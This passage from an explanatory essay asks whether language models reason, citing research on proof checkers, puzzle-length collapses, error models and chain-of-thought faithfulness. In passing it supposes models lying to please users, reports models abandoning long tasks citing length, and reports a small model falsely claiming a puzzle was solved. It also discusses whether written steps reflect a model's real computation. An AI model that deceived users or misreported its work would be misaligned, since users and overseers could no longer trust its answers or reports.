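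So for a proof the doubt has to be about how the system found those reasons. Suppose that a proof needs 50 steps and that a system picks a valid step 90% of the time. The chance that it gets through all 50 is

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, or about 1 in 200

Now add a checker that rejects each bad step at once and allows up to three tries. The chance of a valid choice at each step rises to 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, and the chance of a whole proof to

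0.999^50 ≈ 0.95

The system's guesses are exactly as good as before. Almost all the improvement comes from the checker, but someone who saw only the finished proof couldn't tell where it came from.

The usual checker in mathematics is Lean, a language in which people or models write proofs as code so that a program can confirm that every step follows. Writing that code used to be very slow. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) points out that OpenAI posted a Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof alongside the ordinary one, and that several other recent AI results have also come with Lean proofs. Kambhampati and Mitchell both think that surrounding software like this, which guides a model and checks its output, is one reason the best systems work. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean.

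Whether Lean weakens the case for reasoning depends on when the system used it. In the example, the checker helped build the proof. In OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes, the agents reached their solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. Used that way, Lean confirms the result but doesn't help find it, although 10,000 agents that can run code have plenty of other ways to catch each other's mistakes.

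When Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean had helped with the unit distance proof, Bubeck seemed to find the question almost meaningless, and said that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". If that is the standard, the unit distance proof is better evidence for his view than Navier–Stokes, the more famous problem. People do use other checkers, though, and a mathematician who repairs a gap that a colleague found in her proof has still been reasoning. But she can usually also see for herself whether a step follows, and a finished proof doesn't show how far the model could do the same.

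Knowing what the model tried and abandoned would help us judge whether it reasoned. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, complains that AI companies rarely disclose failed approaches, though his concern is that dead ends in mathematics often lead to later discoveries. Sensible attempts that failed for interesting reasons would look like the work of someone thinking about the problem, while thousands of unrelated attempts would look like the system in the example.

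A proof can also be correct without helping anyone understand the subject. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof but find it very hard to learn from. In the companion paper on unit distances, Thomas Bloom gave a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the unit-distance proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem. The complaint that a proof teaches little is a fair criticism of the writing, but it is weak evidence about reasoning, since many people who reason well explain themselves badly.

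Bubeck would rather talk about what the models can do than why they can do it. Mitchell grants that knowing what a model can do may be enough in some fields. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is useful although nobody knows exactly what associations it relies on. But she wants right answers for the right reasons so that people can trust the models, including in subjects such as law, where there is no proof checker like Lean.

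### What a new result rules out

The model had no stored solution to the unit distance problem, and it disproved a conjecture that most mathematicians believed, so it wasn't repeating the majority opinion either. This rules out the crudest sceptical account, that a model works like the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds conversations by searching a giant table of every possible exchange. Millière and Buckner point out that researchers have directly shown models producing text absent from their training data.

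They also describe a subtler sceptic, who says that models interpolate, handling new cases that lie among familiar ones, rather than extrapolate beyond them. Whether a case lies among familiar ones depends on how one measures similarity. Both the geometry and the number theory were in the literature, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two proofs, so connecting them might count as either interpolation or extrapolation. The proof's novelty therefore doesn't refute Kambhampati, who can say that the model stitched it together by approximate retrieval.

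Experiments can be more precise when researchers control the training data. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe a test in which researchers trained the Othello network only on games that started with three of the four possible first moves. The network played just as well in games that started with the fourth. It can't have memorised those games, but the local rules of thumb it seems to rely on would often carry over to them.

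The novelty of a proof is much stronger evidence against stored answers than against rules of thumb. Shortcuts alone are an unattractive explanation of the unit distance proof because so many steps had to be valid together. But one proof doesn't show how far the method extends. A model might handle long arguments in number theory and still go wrong in an easier subject where it had less practice.

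### The argument from answering questions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that nobody needs a famous theorem to show that models reason. They start with ChatGPT telling a user that the capital of France is Paris, and build up from there:

1. ChatGPT understands the question and answers it correctly, as it does with countless others.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and whatever it knows, it also believes.
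3. To answer is to act. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals.
4. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to fit questions, can reason.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with a human being. They treat its ability to answer questions as strong evidence of a mind, not as all there is to having one, just as finding Jones beside a corpse with a knife in his hand is strong evidence that he is the murderer. They argue that the mere possibility of a machine that talks without understanding anything doesn't weaken this evidence, any more than the mere possibility that Jones is innocent weakens the evidence against him.

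Some people would accept only the first step. Cappelen and Dever reply that teachers infer what students know from their answers, and that refusing to do the same for a model without giving a reason would be special pleading.

The argument therefore depends mostly on its first step. To critics who say that models only seem to answer, Cappelen and Dever reply that people are very good at recognising minds. By their estimate, people get this right well over 99% of the time, hardly ever mistaking a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for an object. They don't consider ELIZA, an early chatbot with canned responses, much of an exception. In a well-known transcript, a company vice-president who took it for a person was complaining after four of its sentences that the conversation was ridiculous.

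But people built up this record when only other people could hold a conversation. Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that we may be detecting human beings rather than minds. They answer that readers readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This shows that people don't depend on a human shape, but they may still depend on human-sounding talk, and developers train language models on enormous amounts of it. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) raises a similar doubt about models that report how confident they are. Because models are trained to mimic such reports, the reports are suspect as evidence of any actual confidence.

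Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that ChatGPT can reason, not that it reasoned on a given occasion. People can reason too, but a person who says "Paris" is normally just remembering. Cappelen and Dever also hold that the answers to their questions don't depend on the details of what goes on inside ChatGPT, and they allow that models may reason very badly in areas where people do well. Someone could accept their conclusion and still expect a model to rely on shortcuts that fail without warning.

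### Whether models have stable beliefs

Cappelen and Dever themselves give an example that complicates inferring a model's beliefs from its answers. Adapting an example from Douglas Hofstadter, they asked an older version of ChatGPT for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It replied that Dave Yeates had walked across at low tide in 1975, in about 5 hours and 2 minutes. They then asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, and it said no, because the water is too deep and the distance too great. Because the two answers conflict, it is hard to say what the model believed.

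They reply that eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, and adults hold on to beliefs despite the evidence, yet nobody concludes that these people have no beliefs. Perfect consistency is too much to ask, but when a child contradicts herself, her other behaviour usually shows what she really thinks. For example, she may insist that there is no biscuit in the tin and still keep looking at it. A model that only produces text gives an observer much less evidence of what it believes.

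*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that, strictly speaking, a simple question-answering system has no beliefs. Such a system doesn't know that a person asked the question, or how its answer will affect that person's beliefs. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole dialogue system built around a model has beliefs, but he concludes that a simple one does not.

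Goldstein and Levinstein take the evidence for beliefs more seriously, but they think instability may be the biggest threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Beliefs are supposed to explain why someone acts consistently over time, but a slight change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently.

They suggest two ways to defend the idea. One is that every conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals. A model that writes poems on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday would then be two agents, and the second would have no interest in poetry. This fits how models adapt to what they read during a conversation and lose that adaptation afterwards. But it doesn't work for the Channel example, because ChatGPT gave its two answers one straight after the other.

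The other defence is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The changing answers would then be evidence of lying. That could explain the Dave Yeates case, since the user had asked for a record and got one. But this defence creates a problem for Cappelen and Dever, whose argument begins by reading a model's beliefs off its answers. An observer can't simply do that if the answers often differ from the beliefs.

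Newer systems offer better evidence than chat does. A coding agent breaks a large job into parts, writes a plan, runs tests and changes the plan when something fails. It is natural to say that the agent believes a file contains a bug and wants to fix it, and an observer can compare what it says with what it does to the file. Goldstein and Levinstein count this as evidence that the agent has beliefs, though they note that the user sets its goal and that a new session normally starts without memory of the last one. They suggest testing how consistently a model keeps its strategy in a game when the instructions change in ways irrelevant to the game.

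## What happens when a familiar problem is altered or lengthened

Kambhampati's group disguised the names in planning problems to test whether GPT-4 was planning or recalling similar plans. Researchers can also change the numbers in a problem or add an irrelevant sentence. If they instead make the problem longer but keep the method the same, the results are harder to interpret, because occasional slips add up even when the method is sound.

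### Changing what shouldn't matter

In 2023, GPT-4 was very good at ordinary addition. Researchers gave it what they called counterfactual tasks, which included adding in base 9, where each column is worth nine times the one to its right. In ordinary base 10, 27 + 15 is 42, but in base 9 it is 43, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with 3 left over. GPT-4 did much worse in base 9, even though the method is the same except for when to carry.

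*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), from researchers at Apple, turned school word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models got some versions of a problem right and others wrong, and did worse when the numbers changed. The researchers also tested adding a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't. In the cafeteria problem, it might be "5 of the apples were slightly smaller than the rest". Adding such sentences sharply reduced accuracy, and some models subtracted the irrelevant number.

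Those models are now out of date, but later models can be tested in a similar way with a new edition of an exam. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, the American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 edition, while models from Anthropic and DeepSeek did worse. One possible explanation is that the older problems were in the training data.

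The same pattern appears in tests of everyday language. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" implies "Some men are playing a sport". Lappin (2026) writes in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that models do well on sentences that resemble their training examples, but their accuracy quickly declines on sentences from other sources. Lappin takes this as a sign of powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. The decline shows that part of the original score depended on patterns specific to the training examples, but it doesn't show how the models got the rest right.

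A high score can hide this problem. Mitchell's group found models using surface shortcuts on visual puzzles that resemble analogies, and Quanta Magazine reports that the models did extremely well on them. Suppose every example in a puzzle turns the largest shape red, and the largest shape is always on the left. The rule "colour the shape on the left red" fits every example and also solves any new puzzle with the same layout. Researchers who only count right answers would not notice the shortcut. To detect it, they would need to ask the model for its rule or put the largest shape on the right.

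### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* mostly concerns length. Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. A checker can slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour.
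- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is the block-stacking problem from Kambhampati's experiments.

The researchers mainly compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. They analysed 25 attempts at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and used a program to check every move. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made it wrong.

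On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both kinds scored close to zero, so the extra training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' scores began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks.

More surprisingly, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though they were well below their token limits. The drop was most noticeable in OpenAI's o3-mini and least noticeable in Claude.

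Shojaee and colleagues also extracted the attempted solutions from Claude's chains of thought. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tended to explore wrong solutions before finding the right one. On the hardest puzzles, it found no right solution and often settled on an early wrong one.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, welcomed the study. He argued that even the latest reasoning models couldn't reason reliably beyond the kinds of problems they had been trained on.

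### Supplying the method

To test whether the models failed because they couldn't work out the solution, Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Performance still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Because models might already have memorized the Hanoi algorithm, the researchers also tried Checker Jumping and got a similar result.

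If the models had already learned the algorithm, supplying it added no information, and the result mainly shows that they had trouble carrying it out. The Checker Jumping result is less helpful than it looks because the algorithm in that prompt tries every possible move and backs up at dead ends. It doesn't specify which move to make, so following it could easily take more work than solving the puzzle directly.

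### How small errors add up

A model that knows the method perfectly will still fail at a long enough puzzle if it occasionally slips. To move n disks, the player has to move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest one, and then put the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Suppose that each move is right with probability p, that mistakes are independent, and that a single mistake spoils the attempt. The chance of a perfect run is then

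P(n) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Perfect run if 99.9% of moves are right | Perfect run if 99.99% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 66% |

This explains how accuracy can fall steeply even if the model uses the same method at 12 disks as at 7 and carries out each move just as well. A score near zero on a long puzzle therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a general procedure.

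But the formula doesn't fit Apple's results very well. If 99.9% of moves were right, the first mistake would come after about 1,000 moves on average. In the 8-disk puzzle, it typically came around move 40 or 50. One mistake in 50 moves means p is about 98%, and at that accuracy a model would solve the 5-disk puzzle only about half the time (0.98³¹ ≈ 0.53). Claude solved it almost every time, which suggests that it made more mistakes per move when the puzzle was bigger.

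In Tower of Hanoi, Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks after getting past move 100 with 10. If the chance of a mistake were the same on every move, the number of disks wouldn't affect when the first mistake came. Puzzle length also doesn't explain why Claude could do 31 moves of Tower of Hanoi but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains fewer examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the model's limit depended partly on what it had seen in training, as we would expect under both Kambhampati's view and the rule-of-thumb view.

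### Errors that depend on each other

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the simple formula fits badly, and they dropped the assumption that mistakes are independent. At each step of a repetitive task, a model should attend to only a few tokens, but they propose that it also picks up a little from irrelevant ones. These inaccuracies build up over a long text, and once they pass a threshold the model writes a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate, r, and the other is roughly how many directions an error can take. With two directions, it reduces to

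accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.000025, accuracy is 98% at 100 steps, 63% at 200 and 22% at 400. Independent errors that also gave 63% at 200 steps would give 80% at 100 and 40% at 400. So errors that depend on each other leave accuracy almost perfect for longer and then bring it down faster, which looks more like a collapse.

They tested this on eight tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with DeepSeek-R1. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. They also supplied a rule for choosing which disk to move. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the rightmost 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, whose rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models' accuracy still collapsed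 on long sequences, and the formula fitted the results.

Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the models' errors weren't failures of reasoning, because following the rule required no reasoning. Apple's researchers had drawn almost the opposite conclusion from similar results. Both groups found that models can't carry out a known method reliably for very long, but they disagree about whether that ability is part of reasoning. Tal Linzen, whose lab at New York University published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people need a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever they call that ability.

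The good fit is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline. Raju and Netrapalli also say a version in which the inaccuracies build up independently fits about as well.

Their formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added ordinary numbers. The model's mistakes followed no regular pattern, and Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made the model follow one method digit by digit, its accuracy fitted the curve. This is some evidence for the rule-of-thumb view in a fairly capable reasoning model, because the model could carry out a general procedure for addition but apparently didn't always use it.

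### Objections to Apple's study

Alex Lawsen published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), within days, and credits Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with writing most of it. Its most damaging objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. Nobody can get six or more pairs of actors and agents across the river in a boat that holds three, yet Apple had counted models' attempts at these puzzles as failures.

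Apple removed those puzzles from a later version of the paper. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the main finding still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in only 11 crossings.

Lawsen also argued that the models were running into their 64,000-token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, listing every move takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so the limit rules out puzzles with 13 or more disks, which Apple also dropped. It can't explain failures at 8 disks, where the list takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models usually made an illegal move long before the end, which a decision to save space doesn't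 fully explain.

In another test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Apple's researchers object that such programs are probably in the training data. Even if the models were recalling the program, they had a method that works for any number of disks, but they couldn't carry it out for long without running the program.

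Chance could also have played a part, because randomly picking one less likely token can ruin a long answer. To test this, Apple reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked the most probable token, and it collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9. Unlucky picks were therefore not the main cause, but small errors could still have added up, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

### Later attempts with other models

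If the models failed mainly because they ran out of room to write out their answers, splitting the task into parts should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by having Gemini 2.5 Pro make a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at 4 disks. The two copies seldom broke the rules, but they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

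Gemini did much better on River Crossing. Once the researchers restricted the test to solvable puzzles, it solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three. It had little difficulty when the boat holds two, including on the three-pair puzzle that Apple's argument now depends on.

The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds, because it can be solved by repeating one routine in which two pairs row over and one pair rows back, for a total of 197 crossings. Every actor always travels with their own agent, so the safety rule is never broken. The result therefore shows that a model can repeat a simple routine for nearly 200 moves, but not that it can plan that many different moves. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such routine works, and the model has to find one of very few valid sequences.

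In *Lost in Context* (2026), Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues separated models that gave up from models that tried and failed. They gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks, all of which fitted within the models' output limits. They then had other language models search the chains of thought for statements that the task was too long to finish. They call this behaviour "context anxiety", though they measured only what the models wrote.

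| Model | Share of its failures in which it gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

The top two are the reasoning models that Apple studied most closely, so Lawsen was partly right about them. But in the newer Claude, nearly nine out of ten failures were real attempts that gave wrong answers.

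Igbinedion and colleagues also trained a small open model on correct solutions that contained no such statements. With 7 disks, signs of giving up fell by almost half, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one more problem out of 30. Getting a model to keep going seems to help little when it can't do the task reliably. The training did carry over to a different puzzle, finding the shortest path across a 5 × 5 grid, where accuracy rose from 3% to 30%.

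### Whether the limits have disappeared or moved

Bubeck says OpenAI's newer models no longer have the problem Apple found, but Quanta Magazine quotes no figures to support this. However, the unit distance proof suggests that a newer model can sustain a much longer argument than the models Apple tested could.

The published experiments mostly suggest that the limits have moved. In the tests by Raju and Netrapalli, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate for longer than the other two models, but on most tasks its accuracy eventually fell along the same kind of curve. On a puzzle like Tower of Hanoi, even a large improvement can look small. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes per move can handle about ten times as many moves, but each added disk doubles the number of moves, so the model can handle only three or four more disks. If the number of moves grew in proportion to the size of the puzzle,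 the same improvement would let the model solve puzzles about ten times as large.

The point at which a model fails can also depend on how the prompt presents the problem. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each number into a polynomial before multiplying, so that every digit had a label for its place. It then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. A single test therefore can't establish a model's limit.

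Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 300 papers in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* and found that language models repeatedly fail in the same ways: their chains of steps are fragile, they do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and they check their own work unreliably. The researchers also warn that better scores may come from prompts, added software or quirks of a test, which makes it hard to tell how much the models' reasoning has improved.

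### Whether models give any warning

The rule-of-thumb view predicts that a model will go past the limits of its rules without any sign of trouble. Shorter chains of thought near the point of collapse and statements that a puzzle is too long look like such signs, but they may not show that the model has detected its method failing. The prompt gives the number of disks, so a model could learn to write less whenever that number is large.

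The models' warnings about length are also inaccurate. Igbinedion and colleagues asked the models afterwards how many tokens their answers had taken. When a model had warned about length, it overestimated by about 24%, and when it hadn't, it underestimated by about 19%. Models also sometimes solved a problem after saying it might be too long. The length of Gemini's output on River Crossing is a more promising warning sign, because it wrote most on the hardest puzzles, not the longest ones. Someone comparing many attempts could use this sign, but a user with a single answer would have nothing to compare it with.

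In other cases, models failed without warning. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives the example of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a 7-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. At move 23 it put a disk on top of a smaller one. After another 40 moves, its output stated that all the disks were on the right peg, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how larger models can also hold on to a mistaken rule. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that it was dealing with some kind of timer and spent the opening clicking around on that basis. GPT-5.5 was more likely to name the right idea but less likely to act on it. In another game, it identified that one thing mirrored another, but then went on to consider Tetris, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Newer models have since scored far higher on these games, but Opus's mistake was the kind that the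 rule-of-thumb view predicts, because it kept acting on a definite theory that didn't apply.

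## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Opus 4.7's mistaken theory about a timer seemed to guide its clicking, but a written step can come before an answer without affecting it. Researchers test for an effect by changing what the model has written and checking whether the answer changes too.

### Why writing things down can help

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a model reads a long list of shuffles and has to say where the ball ends up. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of rounds of work in one forward pass. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason internally, calls this the main limit on reasoning without written steps. The network could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles. But a longer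 list needs more rounds, and the number of layers stays the same.

Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit, because each result goes back in at the bottom layer on the next pass. If the model writes down where the ball is after each shuffle, each pass only has to handle one shuffle. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads in trained models that retrieve the last intermediate result and carry it forward.

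Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the steps add. They studied an idealised transformer and relied on some widely believed but unproved conjectures about computation. With no written steps, even the best possible weights wouldn't let it solve every case of certain simple problems, such as whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. What it can do with written steps depends on how their number grows with the length of the input:

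- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length (about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens), the transformer gains very little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, like the cups.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in what computer scientists call polynomial time.

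Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, that T written steps are enough for any calculation a circuit of T logic gates can do. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division, can be done in parallel, and a shallow network managed it without written steps. The other three, which included combining shuffles, probably can't be done in parallel. On those tasks, networks needed many layers or failed without written steps, but a few layers were enough with them.

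These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The steps also don't have to make sense to a reader for the proofs to hold. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes between tokens as information carried from one pass to the next and tokens as English text. A model could in principle record the ball's position in a sentence about the weather.

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), researchers removed everything except numbers and symbols from the steps, and performance hardly changed. They then replaced the written numbers with special tokens that had no meaning in English. With these tokens, the model did better than with ordinary steps at multiplying two five-digit numbers, but worse on another kind of problem, where each token had to store a larger number. For calculations like these, performance seems to depend on the stored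 results rather than the sentences around them.

### Four ways to interfere with the steps

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that researchers still use. The cafeteria problem, whose written steps are 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, illustrates what each test can reveal.

A researcher can cut off the written steps partway and ask for the answer immediately. If the model still gives the same answer, it didn't need the missing steps. It may have used them anyway when it wrote them out in full, as someone who knows 7 × 8 by heart might still add it up on paper.

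Another test inserts a mistake into the written steps, such as 23 − 20 = 4, and lets the model continue. An answer of 10 would show that the model used the mistaken step. The correct answer, 9, is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the step or noticed that it was wrong.

Rewording the steps tests whether their exact phrasing carries hidden information. If the model answers less accurately when a paraphrase such as "three apples are left after lunch" replaces the original sentence, something other than the sentence's meaning was helping.

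Finally, the researcher can replace all the written steps with dots, which give the network extra tokens to process but no information. If it does as well with the dots as with the steps, the benefit came from the extra processing.

Lanham's group applied these tests to an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on school science questions. The model got 96% of the easier science questions right without a chain of thought.

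In one of the algebra questions, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's working. The model clearly used the altered step, because it went on to calculate 6% instead of 7.2%. None of the options was 6%, and it chose 4.67%.

Rewording the steps made little difference to accuracy, and replacing them with dots gave no improvement over answering immediately. So for this model, neither information hidden in their phrasing nor extra processing explained the benefit of the steps.

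A model's answers can also depend on the written steps even when the steps barely improve accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the chain of thought raised accuracy by only one point, but the model's answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except algebra.

On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their written steps than smaller ones did. This makes sense if a larger model can do more of the computation in a single pass. A test result therefore applies to a particular model on a particular kind of problem, and may not hold for the next model.

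Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, ran the simplest test on newer models, asking for only the final number on 100 school maths problems. Without the written steps, GPT-5.2 changed its answer in 54% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 27%. Mehta points out that this measures whether the steps were necessary, not whether they had an effect. The numbers also look unreliable. Claude's figure rose to 89% when Mehta sampled five chains for each problem instead of one, although sampling more chains shouldn't change how the model produces each one.

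### Dots in place of steps

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) describes a task where dots helped, a year after Lanham's group found no benefit from them. The model reads a list of digit pairs, such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and has to say whether any three add up to zero when it adds the first digits and the second digits separately and ignores the tens. Here 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. A small four-layer transformer got every problem right when it had a row of dots before the answer, but did badly without dots, even with five times as much training.

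The dots help because the network does a separate calculation at each one. At one dot it can add 05 and 75, at the next 05 and 22, and so on, and the following layer can look for a third item that completes each sum. These additions don't depend on each other, whereas in following the cups, each position depends on the one before. Every dot is the same token, so no result goes back in at the bottom layer, and more dots allow more calculations in parallel but not a longer sequence of them. Pfau and colleagues therefore say that dots can't replace a chain of thought for problems that have to be solved in sequence.

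The model also learned to use the dots only from examples whose written steps could all be done in parallel. It didn't learn to use them from steps that depended on one another, which is how people usually write.

Large models have since learned to use filler without any such training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 short systems of equations and told it to answer directly. It solved 31% of them without filler and 61% with filler between the question and the answer. Counting (1 2 3 4 5) worked about as well as dots on these tasks, but scrambled sequences worked less well. The gains varied a lot by task, and on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

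The researchers could also see the network's internal states at the dots. In questions like the tungsten one, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the question wrong, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

To test whether the answer depended on these states, the researchers copied them at the dots from one run into another. On questions that added a number to a single fact, such as Mozart's age when he died, the model then gave the answer from the run the states came from 13% of the time. The states therefore had some effect, but usually not enough to replace the answer.

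Brauer and colleagues then compared the dots with ordinary written steps. With dots, the intermediate results appeared in the same order as when the model answered immediately, from lower layers to higher ones, as if a single pass had been spread over more tokens. With written steps, each result appeared in the network just before the model wrote it down. So success with dots shows that a model can do some hidden calculation, but not that its written steps work the same way as dots.

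### Training on the wrong steps

Quanta Magazine reports that when Kambhampati's lab replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, a model did no worse at a formal reasoning task. Models that the lab trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right solution.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model needs meaningful steps to do well, but they don't show that a model trained on correct steps ignores them. The content of irrelevant steps doesn't indicate the answer, so a model trained on them may learn to solve the problem some other way, possibly using the irrelevant text as the other models used dots.

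Results from small models trained on mazes may also not carry over to large language models. The small models have seen steps only in mazes, while a large model has been trained on an enormous amount of text in which conclusions depend on what comes before them. That training encourages a model far more strongly to use the content of a step. Some evidence from large models is similar to the maze results, as Li and colleagues cite studies in which worked examples in a prompt still helped when their reasoning was wrong. But those examples show the model what sort of answer to write, and the model then writes its own steps for the new problem.

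In 2024, Pfau's group thought that the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler such as dots. Two years later, some large models did, with no special training. Experiments on small models can show that this kind of network can do without meaningful steps, but finding out whether a large model does so on a given problem requires testing that model.

### Steps with almost no effect

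Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested large models one step at a time. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, asked for the final answer straight after it, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well:

score = ½ × ( |P₁ − P₂| + |P₃ − P₄| )

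When the earlier steps are intact, P₁ is the probability with the step intact and P₂ is the probability with it altered. P₃ and P₄ are the same two probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. Comparing P₃ with P₄ helps detect steps that repeat something the model has already written. If the four probabilities are 0.90, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.10, altering the step lowers the probability by only 0.02 when the earlier steps are intact but by 0.30 when they are altered, so the score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16.

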